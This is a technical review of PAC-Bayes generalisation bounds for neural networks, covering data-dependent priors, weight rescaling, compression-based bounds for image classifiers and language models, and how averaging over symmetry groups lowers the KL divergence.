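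A harder test is to fix the posterior's mean at the weights that SGD finds, so that the search for a posterior cannot move it towards the prior. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, Dziugaite and colleagues obtained a bound of about 11%, compared with the previous best published figure of 46%, which came from a method based on compressing the network. Their bounds became looser as SGD reached lower training error. They suggest that the extra training adds variation to the weights that a prior trained on part of the data cannot predict.

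### Why some of the data can beat the best fixed prior

A prior may depend on the distribution that produces the data, but not on the sample. Alquier describes theoretical bounds whose prior favours predictors with a low true risk. Nobody can compute such a prior, because the true risk is unknown, but it helps prove how fast a bound shrinks as the sample grows.

For a fixed training method, the data-independent prior with the smallest average divergence is the average of the posteriors over all possible samples, which Dziugaite and colleagues call the oracle prior. They prove that a prior trained on part of the sample can give a tighter bound than the oracle prior, even though fewer examples then remain for the bound. This happens when the divergence per remaining example falls by more than any rise in the training error measured on those examples, plus a small allowance for the smaller sample.

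One example is a linear classifier that makes a single pass through 100 examples. Each input has a useful part and 1,000 coordinates of pure noise. The step size is 1 for the first example, ½ for the second and 1/100 for the last, so the noise in the early examples has a large influence on the final weights. No prior chosen before seeing those examples can predict that noise. The oracle prior gives a bound above 100%. A prior that depends on the first 24 examples gives a bound of about 15%, computed on the other 76.

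SGD shows a similar pattern in real networks. Dziugaite and colleagues ran it twice from the same initial weights, once on all the data and once on only a first portion, presented in the same order in both runs. The larger the portion, the more closely the final weights of the two runs agreed. Most of the variation in the result therefore comes from early in training.

### Making fuller use of the data

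The drawback of splitting the sample is that the examples used for the prior no longer count in the bound's denominator. In *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018), Dziugaite and Roy avoid the split by choosing the prior with a differentially private algorithm. With such an algorithm, changing one training example changes the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. The prior can then use the whole sample, but the bound needs a correction that loosens it.

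This approach gave weaker results in practice. On the fully connected MNIST network, the tightest bound was 21%, for a classifier with a test error of 12%. A classifier with an error of 6% had a bound of 65%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also point out that the privacy argument applied to the limiting distribution of the training algorithm, so privacy was not guaranteed for a run of finite length.

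A more recent method keeps the split but recovers some of the lost information. Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024), and Seldin includes it in a 2025 textbook. Suppose each posterior becomes the prior for the next batch of data. An ordinary bound on the last posterior depends only on the size of the last batch, however much data went into the prior. Wu and colleagues instead write the posterior's true risk as

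R(Q) = [ R(Q) − γR(P) ] + γR(P)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. They bound the bracket, called the excess loss, separately. They then treat R(P) in the same way, using the prior before it, and continue back to the first one. If the posterior and the prior make mostly the same mistakes, the excess loss can vary little from example to example, which allows a small margin. The Seeger-Maurer bound cannot exploit low variance, so the method needs a different inequality for this term.

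### Comparison with a held-out test set

Testing a network on held-out data is a much simpler way to get a guarantee. On Dziugaite and Roy's digit task, it gave bounds of about 3%, compared with 16% to 22% from PAC-Bayes. It also needs no prior and applies to an ordinary network with fixed weights.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues argue that a PAC-Bayes bound does not require withholding data from training, and they call this self-certified learning. They also used the bounds to choose settings such as the learning rate, a step that normally requires a validation set.

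Their own MNIST results show little of this advantage. With the objective in the table above, the posterior had the same test error as the prior's mean for both networks, even though the prior's mean was learned from the first part of the data alone. For the convolutional network, the divergence between posterior and prior was only about 3, so the two were almost identical, and the bound was close to an ordinary test-set bound on the 30,000 images that the prior had not used. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* shows that when posterior and prior coincide, the smallest bound its analysis permits equals the standard Chernoff bound for a test set.

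On CIFAR-10, some posteriors learned more from the second part of the data, but their bounds were looser. For a nine-layer network with a prior trained on half of the data, the prior's mean had a test error of 25.2%. One objective reduced this to 24.5%, with a bound of 30.3%. Another reduced it to 23.1%, but with a bound of 37.3%. Ordinary training reached a test error of 19.5%.

A held-out set also doesn't need to be large. In these experiments, the ordinary networks trained on 96% of the MNIST training images or 95% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and the remaining images were used to choose the settings. The table below shows the limits that Chernoff's inequality would give for a fresh held-out set of the same size (2,400 or 2,500 images) if the error on it matched the measured test error. The probability of failure is 3.5%, as for the PAC-Bayes bounds.

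| Data and network | Ordinary test error | Held-out limit | Stochastic test error | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.5% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.9% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 14.1% | 16.0% | 14.6% | 18.1% |

The PAC-Bayes figures use the objective designed for small losses and a prior trained on half of MNIST or 70% of CIFAR-10. A different objective lowers the CIFAR-10 bound to 16.7%, still above the held-out limit. The two methods are nearly equal for the convolutional MNIST network. In all three cases, the ordinary network has the lower test error and the lower limit.

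Withholding data should hurt most when there is little of it. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* examines this case, with sample sizes of around 30. It optimises both the prior and the form of the bound for tightness on simple synthetic tasks. The resulting PAC-Bayes guarantees are competitive with Chernoff bounds from a test set, but looser than the sharpest test-set bounds.

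Dziugaite and colleagues accept that anyone who only wants the tightest guarantee should use most of the data for training and a small fraction for testing. They defend PAC-Bayes bounds because these help explain why a network generalises, while a held-out test only confirms that it does. A PAC-Bayes bound connects generalisation to a property of training, such as how well part of the data predicts the final weights.

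This defence suits their experiments with SGD weights better than it suits the results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. When a posterior barely moves from a well-trained prior, the evidence that the prior generalises comes from the examples it was not trained on, as in a held-out test, and the small divergence does not explain why it generalises.

### Rescaling the weights without changing the function

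Even with a good prior and posterior, the divergence can be larger than necessary because it compares weights, while the risk depends only on the network's function. This is especially clear in networks with the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c does not change the network's function.

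*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) uses a single hidden unit to show that rescaling weights can increase the divergence between posterior and prior without changing the predictor. The unit computes w₂ · max(w₁x, 0). Both weights have a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a posterior with mean 1 and variance 1, so the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is 1. Multiplying w₁ by c = 10 and dividing w₂ by c changes the posterior means to 10 and 0.1 and the variances to 100 and 0.01. The stochastic predictor stays the same, but the divergence rises to about 99. Increasing c further makes the divergence arbitrarily large.

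One remedy is to measure the divergence after mapping the weights to a representation that rescaling does not affect. One such representation lists the product of the weights along each path through the network, together with the sign of each weight. The PAC-Bayes proof still works because the loss depends on the weights only through this representation. The data processing inequality guarantees that applying the same map to two distributions never increases their divergence, so the new bound is at least as tight as the old one.

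The new divergence is generally impractical to compute because a product of normally distributed weights is not normally distributed, and different paths share weights, so their products are not independent. Rouchouse and colleagues therefore use a weaker but computable version, looking for the scaling factors that minimise the ordinary divergence between weights. They can do this even after seeing the data because the rescaled posterior is just another posterior.

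The algorithm adjusts one hidden unit at a time, using an exact formula for the best factor with the other factors held fixed. If a unit has as many incoming weights as outgoing weights, the best factor makes the sum of expected squares the same for both groups. For a normal prior centred at zero, Rouchouse and colleagues prove that there is a single best set of factors and that repeated adjustments converge to it.

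The experiments used fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and a CIFAR-10 network with about 5.2 million. Rescaling typically made the divergence about four times smaller and halved the bound, as expected because the bound grows with the square root of the divergence. It also made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous.

Part of this gain may come from correcting a poorly scaled prior. In the MNIST experiments, the prior's standard deviation was 1 and the posterior's was 0.03. By the Gaussian formula, this difference alone adds 3.0 per weight to the KL divergence, or about 75,000 for the smallest network, which trained on only 55,000 images. Each first-layer unit in that network has 784 incoming weights and at most a few dozen outgoing ones, so scaling up the incoming weights brings most of the posterior variances closer to the prior's. Choosing v from a list, as Dziugaite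 and Roy did, would also reduce part of this divergence.

Rouchouse and colleagues used priors centred at zero throughout, so they did not test how much rescaling would help a prior centred at the initial weights. Rescaling may help little when the prior is trained on part of the data. The fully connected MNIST network of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had a divergence of only about 30, and reducing that divergence to zero would lower the 2.8% bound by less than half a percentage point.

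## What do priors that favour compressible networks achieve?

While a Gaussian prior favours networks whose weights lie near a chosen centre, some priors favour networks with a short description, wherever their weights lie. The KL divergence in the bound is then essentially the size of the compressed network's file, so compressing a trained network well gives a good bound for the compressed version.

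### Turning code lengths into probabilities

Suppose a code gives each network h a string of l(h) bits from which a computer can rebuild it, and no string is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality then implies that the values 2^(−l(h)) sum to at most 1 over all networks. Dividing each value by this sum gives a prior in which each extra bit halves a network's probability.

If the posterior puts all its probability on one network h, then

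KL(Q||P) = ln(1/P(h)) ≤ l(h) ln 2

where ln 2, about 0.693, converts bits into the natural-logarithm units of the divergence. Because the prior covers a list of networks, the bound applies to an ordinary network with fixed weights.

Compressed files often do not mark their own end, so the code must also specify their length. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) accounts for this by adding −ln m(l) to the divergence, where l is the file's length and m is a probability distribution over lengths, chosen in advance. Spreading m evenly over all lengths up to 2⁷² bits adds only about 50. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) adds a smaller term, 2 ln l.

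The code must not depend on the training sample. The decompression program, the architecture and the random seed can be fixed in advance without adding to the file's length, but the file must record any choice made with the data. This usually takes few bits. Lotfi and colleagues list a full grid of settings with 720 combinations, and specifying one of them takes 10 bits.

### A worked example

Lotfi and colleagues compressed a network that classifies the ten MNIST digits to 0.38 KB, or 3,113 bits. The divergence is at most

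3,113 × 0.693 + 2 ln 3,113 ≈ 2,158 + 16 = 2,174

With 60,000 images and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side of the Seeger-Maurer bound is (2,174 + 9.2)/60,000, or 0.0364. If we assume that the compressed network misclassifies 4% of the training images, its true risk is at most 11.6%. McAllester's form gives 17.5%. Lotfi and colleagues also report a bound of 11.6%, using Catoni's form, so the real training error was probably close to 4%. Storing every weight as an uncompressed 32-bit number would make the bound vacuous, as the earlier count for the two-class digit network showed.

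The guarantee covers only the compressed network. Compression usually deletes or rounds weights, so the original and compressed networks can give different answers, and the bound must use the compressed network's training error. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether the compressed network's performance can be used to bound the original's.

### The first bounds for ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues used standard methods to compress a network trained on MNIST. They deleted all but 1.5% of the weights and rounded the rest to 16 shared values, which gave a file of 8.1 KB. Adding a little random noise to the remaining weights barely changed the predictions, so some of the file's bits specified irrelevant detail. A prior that allows for this reduced the effective size to 6.2 KB. The resulting error bound was 46%, which Dziugaite and colleagues later improved to 11%. Because of the noise, the 46%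 bound applies to a stochastic network.

ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Zhou and colleagues compressed a small network designed for mobile devices to an effective size of 350 KB and bounded its error rate by 96.5%. Random guessing has an error rate of 99.9%, so the bound is barely non-vacuous. The network classified 65% of the training images correctly.

### Training a network to be compressible

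Lotfi and colleagues obtained much shorter files by restricting the network during training. They wrote its D weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw

where θ₀ is the random initial weights, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and w is a list of d numbers. Training adjusts only w, so the weights can move in only d random directions. A seed regenerates θ₀ and P, and the file needs to store only w. For MNIST, d was 1,000.

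The next step is quantisation, which rounds each number in w to one of a few shared levels, often seven. Training continues during this step and adjusts both w and the levels, so the network can partly compensate for the rounding.

Finally, arithmetic coding gives common levels shorter codes than rare ones. If level k makes up a fraction pₖ of the numbers, each number takes about −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ bits on average. With seven levels this is at most 2.81 bits, so 1,000 numbers take at most about 2,810 bits. Storing the levels and their frequencies adds 182 bits.

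Increasing d lowers the training error but lengthens the file, so Lotfi and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that gave the lowest bound. The previous best bounds in the table also use data-independent priors. Lotfi and colleagues computed several of these bounds by running the method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues on additional datasets. The last column shows bounds for networks that started from weights trained on another dataset.

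| Dataset | File size | Bound | Previous best | Bound with pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 46.5% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 89.9% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 100% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | 46.3 KB | 93.5% | 96.5% | – |

The paper's text gives 94.1% for ImageNet, slightly above the 93.5% in its tables.

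Most of the improvement comes from the random subspace. When Lotfi and colleagues deleted weights instead and kept the other steps, the MNIST file grew to 6.5 KB and the bound rose to 47.9%. On CIFAR-10, the file grew to 57.8 KB and the bound became vacuous.

We can estimate from the file sizes how much accuracy this compression loses. On CIFAR-10, a 1.2 KB file gives a divergence of about 0.14 per training image, so a bound of 58.2% implies a training error of about 32%. For ImageNet, the implied training error is over 70%. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, retested this type of bound and also found that most of the bound's value comes from the quantised network's training error, so they doubt that the bound explains why the original network generalises.

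Pre-training helps because the pre-trained weights count as part of the prior, so the compressed file only has to describe how the final weights differ from them. On CIFAR-10, pre-training shortened the file only from 1.2 KB to 1.0 KB, but the implied training error fell from about 32% to 14%. The guarantee is conditional on the pre-trained weights and is not an explanation of why they are useful.

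Lotfi and colleagues also trained the starting weights on part of the same dataset. The best value of d was then zero, which means no further training. The bounds fell to 1.4% on MNIST, 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet, but each was essentially a held-out test of the starting network.

### Equivariant networks have shorter codes on symmetric data

In one experiment, Lotfi and colleagues tested whether built-in symmetry makes a network more compressible. They compared two convolutional networks, both Wide ResNets. One was equivariant under rotations by multiples of 45 degrees, and the other had no built-in rotation symmetry. The equivariant network had 1.451 million parameters. They widened the ordinary one until it had 1.447 million, so that the number of parameters could not explain any difference.

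An equivariant network and a non-equivariant one were each trained on RotMNIST, a set of 12,000 rotated digits, and on the usual upright MNIST digits. Both could fit the rotated digits, but the equivariant network did so with a shorter code and had a smaller generalisation bound. On upright digits, it had neither advantage.

An equivariant network's architecture is fixed in advance, so the code needs no bits to describe the symmetry. An ordinary network has to learn from the data how to treat each digit at different angles, and what it learns adds bits to the file. Averaging a predictor over a group can save bits in a similar way, by removing differences within an orbit. When the digits are all upright, handling other angles correctly does not reduce the training error, so few bits can be saved.

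The comparison within each dataset is well controlled, but RotMNIST has only a fifth as many training images as MNIST. Each bit of code length therefore adds five times as much to the divergence per image, so differences in code length matter more on RotMNIST.

### What happens when the data lose their structure

Lotfi and colleagues also altered the data while keeping the networks the same. They used CIFAR-10 and two networks with about 500,000 parameters each, one convolutional and the other fully connected with three hidden layers of 150 units.

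| Data | Code length | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | Shorter for the convolutional network | Lower for the convolutional network |
| Shuffled pixels | Much longer than before for the convolutional network | Lower for the fully connected network |
| Shuffled labels | Longer than the training labels for any network that fits them | 100% for both networks |

A convolutional network's shared filters help when neighbouring pixels form edges and textures, and shuffling the pixels destroys those patterns. A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so shuffling every image in the same way does not hurt its performance.

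A counting argument shows why no compression method could give a useful bound for the networks trained on shuffled labels. Labels for 50,000 images in ten classes take 50,000 × log₂ 10 bits, or 20.3 KB. If a network reproduces all the labels, they can be recovered from the network and the images, so the network's file serves as a description of the labels. There are so few short strings that fewer than one in a thousand random sets of labels can be shortened by even 11 bits. A network that fits random labels perfectly therefore almost certainly needs a file of about 20.3 KB or more.

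At that size, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3, per image. With no training errors, the Seeger-Maurer limit is 1 − exp(−2.3), or 90%, the error rate of random guessing. By contrast, Lotfi and colleagues described the real CIFAR-10 labels in 8.6 KB, including the network and the information needed to correct its predictions.

### Language models: documents as data points

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, guessing uniformly gives a loss of 15.6 bits, so a bound above that is vacuous.

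Language modelling breaks two assumptions of the earlier bounds. Tokens in a text depend on one another, and the loss is unbounded because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) avoids the dependence by treating whole documents as the data points. It assumes that the documents are independent and uses the average loss per token in each one.

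To limit the loss, they mix the model's predictions with uniform guessing:

smoothed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/V

where V is the size of the vocabulary. With α = 0.1, no token can cost more than about 18.9 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. The loss then has a known range Δ, and the margin is Δ√[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)] for m documents. An extra term allows for estimating the training loss from only 10,000 documents.

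Treating documents as data points makes the sample much smaller, so the model needs extreme compression. Lotfi and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 small from scratch. They wrote the change to each selected weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, a method called LoRA, and confined the entries of those matrices to a random subspace. This gave a bound of 12.1 bits per token, compared with 13.1 for LoRA alone and 14.6 for the subspace alone.

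Here the compressed network performed much worse than the original. On held-out text, it had a loss of 10.5 bits and often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The original network had a loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.8 bits, which is vacuous. As with the shuffled images, destroying structure loosened the bounds. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens in each training sequence, the bound on the error rate for predicting the next token became vacuous.

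### Tokens as data points

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, count every token as a data point, which increases the sample size to billions or trillions. Tokens depend on one another, so they use a martingale argument instead of assuming independence. At each position, they take the average loss the model would have if the next token were drawn afresh after the same context, and subtract the loss on the actual token. Given the context, this difference is zero on average, so the running total of these differences is a martingale. Azuma's inequality limits how far the total can drift from zero if each difference is bounded.

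The resulting guarantee is narrower because it bounds the average loss only on new next tokens in contexts that occur in the training text. Lotfi and colleagues argue that it is still informative because many contexts have many plausible continuations. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the bounded quantity had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. But larger models tend to do better on both measures, so the high correlation is weak evidence that the guarantee extends to new contexts.

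With so many data points, quantising an ordinary trained model is enough to give a non-vacuous bound. The LLaMA2 models in the table use 2 bits per parameter, and their bounds use 1.2 trillion tokens of text, compared with about 9 billion for the GPT-2 bounds.

| Model | Parameters | Bound, bits per token | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 7.6 | 15.6 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 10.5 | 15.6 |
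| LLaMA2 | 7 billion | 4.3 | 15.0 |
| LLaMA2 | 70 billion | 6.4 | 15.0 |

Larger models have worse bounds here because the file grows with the number of parameters. For the next-token error rate, 2 bits per parameter gives a margin of about 6 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. The actual bounds are 47.5% and 58.3%.

The bounds reflect more than simple word statistics. Lotfi and colleagues also computed them for Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of short sequences. The best Markov chain bound was 10.5 bits, using one preceding token. With four, it rose to 22.4 bits because the tables of counts became so long. Versions of GPT-2 small improved steadily with more context.

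### Bounds that improve with scale

People usually train a larger model on more text. For a fixed amount of computation, the lowest loss comes from using about 20 tokens per parameter. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models trained in roughly this proportion. They replaced Azuma's inequality with one that takes advantage of low variation in the loss. With losses measured in natural-logarithm units, called nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), the bound is

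expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

where C is the code length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, plus a negligible term. Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The term √(2C) is a cost of smoothing, and the quantisation gap is the rise in training loss caused by rounding the weights. The training loss is the original model's, but the expected loss on the left is that of the smoothed and quantised model.

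In an example from Finzi and colleagues, 3 bits per parameter makes C about 1/9. The training loss is about 2 nats, and the bound is about 1.8 nats higher. Random guessing gives a loss of about 11 nats. The largest term in the gap between the bound and the training loss is C ln V, which contributes 1.2 nats. The corresponding term from Azuma's inequality depends on the square root of C and would be at least 2.6 nats.

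For the Pythia language models, quantised to 4 bits per parameter, the bound improved with model size because the training loss, the variation and the quantisation gap all fell. C stayed the same because the file size grew in proportion to the number of tokens. The largest term could shrink only if the code's length grew more slowly than the number of parameters.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) provides such a code by describing how to train a model instead of listing its weights. At each step, a "student" model generates numbered batches of text from a known random seed. A "teacher" model, trained on real data, selects one by a rule that makes the selected batch follow the teacher's distribution. The student trains on that batch, and the code records only the batch's number. Anyone with the code and the seed can repeat the training and recover the student exactly.

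Recording each choice takes roughly KL(teacher||student) bits, so the file's length depends on how much the two models disagree and not directly on the number of parameters. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the file took close to 1 bit per parameter, and this ratio fell as the models grew. Reducing 4 bits per parameter to 1 lowers the C ln V term from about 1.5 nats to 0.4. The bound was tighter than one for a hypothetical 4-bit code that loses no accuracy, and it improved with scale.

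Creating these files can take impractically long because the time needed to find a suitable batch grows exponentially with the divergence. Qiu and colleagues therefore calculated the code length without creating the files. Their method takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training, and its guarantee applies only to the student, not to the teacher.

### Fine-tuning a language model

Codes can be much shorter if the file only has to describe a small change to an existing model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this to models that learn from automatically checked answers, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Each problem is a data point, and the bound gives a lower limit on average accuracy, which needs no smoothing because it already lies between 0 and 1.

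The model chooses its tokens at random, which adds a second source of chance. Zhu and colleagues separate this randomness from the model by drawing a random number for every possible token from a fixed Gumbel distribution. They add these numbers to the model's scores, scaled by the sampling temperature, and pick the token with the highest total. This gives exactly the same token probabilities as ordinary sampling. The answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the model, so the usual argument for a finite or countable list of models applies.

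To keep the file small, they first fine-tune a teacher without restricting its size. They then train a student to imitate the teacher by adjusting very few numbers, sometimes only one, and quantise the result. If the change takes 100 bits to store and there are 10,000 training problems, the margin is about 6.4 percentage points when many answers are sampled for each problem.

Across mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the fine-tuned model's. The students kept 84–97% of the performance of standard LoRA fine-tuning. The guarantee applies to the quantised student and holds only if the base model was not trained on the problems used in the bound, because the base model is part of the prior.

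## How does averaging a predictor over a symmetry group lower the bound?

Averaging a predictor over a symmetry group removes any difference in how it treats the members of one orbit. If we average every predictor under both the prior and the posterior, the KL divergence between the two distributions can fall but never rise. This is because applying the same map to two distributions never increases their KL divergence, whether or not the map involves symmetry.

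### Merging predictors never raises the divergence

Let T be a fixed map that turns each predictor h into another predictor, T(h). It may turn several predictors into the same one. Drawing h from the prior P and applying T gives a new distribution, T(P), and the posterior Q gives T(Q) in the same way. The data processing inequality, which also supported the rescaling argument for ReLU networks, is

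KL(T(Q)||T(P)) ≤ KL(Q||P)

Lyle and colleagues prove that KL(T(Q)||T(P)) cannot exceed KL(Q||P) by calculating the KL divergence of the pair (h, T(h)) in two ways. By the chain rule, this divergence equals the divergence of either member plus the average divergence of the other given the first. If we start with h, the second term is zero because h determines T(h), so the total is KL(Q||P). If we start with T(h), the same total is KL(T(Q)||T(P)) plus the average divergence of h given T(h). That average is never negative, so KL(T(Q)||T(P)) is at most the total.

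For example, suppose P is spread evenly over four predictors, a, b, c and d, and T merges a with b and c with d. If Q puts all its probability on a, the divergence is ln 4, or 1.39. After the merger, Q puts all its probability on one of two equally likely predictors, so the divergence falls to ln 2, or 0.69. The other 0.69 came from Q favouring a over b. If Q is instead spread evenly over a and b, the divergence is 0.69 both before and after, because Q, like P, gives a and b equal probability.

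The map must not depend on the training sample. Otherwise T(P) would depend on it too, and the usual proof of the bound would fail.

### The symmetrisation gap

Let A be the averaging operator, so that for an invariant task A(f)(x) is the average of f(gx) over the group. Let P° and Q° be the distributions that result from averaging every predictor drawn from P and Q. Lyle and colleagues call the fall in divergence the symmetrisation gap:

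KL(Q||P) − KL(Q°||P°) = E_Q[ ln( q(f) / q°(A(f)) ) ]

Here q(f) is the probability of f under Q divided by its probability under P, and q° is the same ratio for Q° and P°. The gap is zero exactly when q takes the same value for all predictors that share an average. It is large when training has strongly favoured some predictors over others with the same average. This can happen when a network learns details that hold only at the angles of its training images.

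Beck and Ochs work through a case with two weights. The predictor is f(x, y) = w₁x + w₂y, and the group contains only the identity and the swap of x and y. Averaging over the two orders replaces both weights with their mean, a = (w₁ + w₂)/2. Under the prior, the weights are independent and normal with means 0 and 0 and variance 1. The posterior has means 1 and 0 and the same variances, so

KL(Q||P) = (1² + 0²)/2 = 1/2

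The mean weight a has variance ½ under both distributions. Its mean is 0 under the prior and ½ under the posterior, which gives

KL(Q°||P°) = (½)² / (2 × ½) = 1/4

The other quarter comes from half the difference between the weights, b = (w₁ − w₂)/2, which also has variance ½ and a mean that moves from 0 to ½. The averaged predictor does not depend on b, so its divergence does not include that quarter.

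How much averaging lowers the divergence depends on the direction in which training moved the weights. The divergence stays at 1 when the two weights have posterior means of 1 and 1, but falls from 1 to 0 when the means are 1 and −1. In the second case, training changed only the difference between the weights, so averaging undoes the effect of training and the averaged posterior equals the averaged prior.

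With so few weights, halving the divergence from 1/2 to 1/4 has little effect on the bound. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it lowers McAllester's margin only from 7.88 to 7.80 percentage points, because the logarithmic terms are much larger than the divergence.

### How the saving grows with the number of weights

Lyle and colleagues extend the calculation to a linear predictor with k weights and the group of all orderings of its k inputs. Averaging again leaves a single number, the mean weight. If there are 1,000 weights and each weight's posterior variance is half its prior variance, averaging reduces the variances' contribution to the divergence from 97 to 0.1.

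The part of the divergence that comes from the means can fall by just as much or not at all. If training moves all 1,000 weights upwards by one prior standard deviation, this adds 500 to the divergence before and after averaging. If each weight instead moves up or down at random by the same amount, this adds 500 before averaging and about 0.5 afterwards.

Another of their examples restricts the predictors to symmetric ones instead of averaging them. A learner sees strings of bits with yes-or-no labels and picks at random among all the functions that agree with the training data. Each distinct training string halves the number of functions that remain, so the divergence is ln 2 times the number of distinct training strings. If the learner considers only functions that ignore the order of the bits, each function's output depends only on the number of 1s in the string, and the divergence is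 ln 2 times the number of distinct counts of 1s among the training strings.

With 1,000 different strings of 20 bits, the divergence is 693 for the unrestricted learner and at most 14.6 for the restricted one, because only 21 counts are possible. If the labels don't depend on the order of the bits, both learners fit the training data perfectly, and McAllester's form limits their error rates to 59% and 12% respectively. The 59% bound is not very loose. If all strings are equally likely, the unrestricted learner has seen fewer than one in a thousand of them and guesses on the rest, so its true risk is close to 50%.

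### Averaging over a sample of transformations

Averaging over only a random sample of transformations, drawn independently of the training data, gives a divergence between the original and the fully averaged one. The sampled average is a fixed map, so it cannot increase the divergence. Averaging its output over the whole group gives the full average, and this second step cannot increase the divergence either.

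Lyle and colleagues also state that adding a transformation never raises the divergence. The two-weight example contradicts this. If the sample contains the identity once and the swap once, the divergence is 1/4. If the third draw is another swap, the averaged weights become (w₁ + 2w₂)/3 and (2w₁ + w₂)/3. These two numbers determine both original weights, so the divergence returns to 1/2.

### Averaging compared with data augmentation

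A network trained with data augmentation can still treat transformed copies of an input differently, so the bound keeps the full divergence, KL(Q||P). Lyle and colleagues prove that Catoni's bound stays valid if the average loss over transformed copies replaces the ordinary training error, provided that all transformed copies of an input are equally likely in the data. But the copies of one image are not independent examples, so rotating each of 10,000 images to 360 angles leaves the sample size n at 10,000.

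Their theorem orders the bounds as follows:

bound with averaging ≤ bound with augmentation = ordinary bound

They point out that this does not order the actual errors, because the bounds are only upper limits.

The ordering also assumes that averaging leaves the training error roughly unchanged. Lyle and colleagues argue that the divergence matters most because a trained network's training error is close to zero. The original network's error is close to zero, but averaging can raise it. A network that classifies its training images correctly only at their original angles may misclassify some of them once its outputs at other angles are averaged in.

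Lyle and colleagues' theorem also includes a tighter augmentation bound, which has no general closed form, and places it between the other two. This ordering does not always hold. If the posterior equals the prior, the divergence is already zero, so averaging cannot reduce it, but the tighter augmentation bound can still be below the ordinary one for the same training error.

*Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) suggests that augmentation can achieve part of the same reduction. It studies networks trained by variational inference, which fits a distribution over the weights by minimising the training loss plus a multiple of the divergence from a prior. It assumes that the group is finite, that training uses every transformed copy of every example, and that each transformation of the input corresponds to a suitable transformation of the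 weights, such as a permutation. If training starts from a prior that these weight transformations leave unchanged, the distribution over weights stays symmetric throughout gradient descent.

The mean prediction over all the weights is then exactly equivariant, although individual networks drawn from the distribution need not be. In the two-weight example, a symmetric posterior has equal mean weights. If it also keeps the prior's variances, the symmetrisation gap is zero, because the difference between the weights contributes nothing to the divergence. The theorem covers an exact average over the weights, but Dong and colleagues show that estimating the average from a finite number of networks introduces a small equivariance error.

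### An experiment with point clouds

Nobody has a practical way to calculate KL(Q°||P°) for a real network. The prior and posterior are normal distributions over weights, but the network's output is a non-linear function of those weights, so the distribution over averaged functions has no simple formula. Lyle and colleagues leave open whether a different prior and posterior would make the calculation feasible.

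Lyle and colleagues therefore compare three architectures with different amounts of built-in symmetry, using Dziugaite and Roy's method to compute the bounds. The task is to classify point clouds from ModelNet10, a dataset with ten kinds of household object, where the order of the points carries no information. The invariant network is a small version of PointNet, which processes each point separately and then takes the maximum of each feature over all the points. The partly invariant network divides the points into eight groups and takes the maximum within each group, so it ignores the order only inside a group. The third network is fully connected after the first layers and has no invariance.

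| Network | Training error | Test error | KL | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.2% | 65% | 24,957 | 175% |
| Partly invariant | 17.2% | 24.8% | 1,992 | 67% |
| PointNet | 24% | 24.5% | 944 | 53.3% |

The fully connected network memorised its training data and generalised badly, and its bound is vacuous. As the symmetry increases, the generalisation gap shrinks from about 65 percentage points to 8 and then to 0.5, and the divergence also falls. The bounds rank the three networks correctly but exaggerate the difference between the two with some invariance, which have almost the same test error but bounds 14 percentage points apart.

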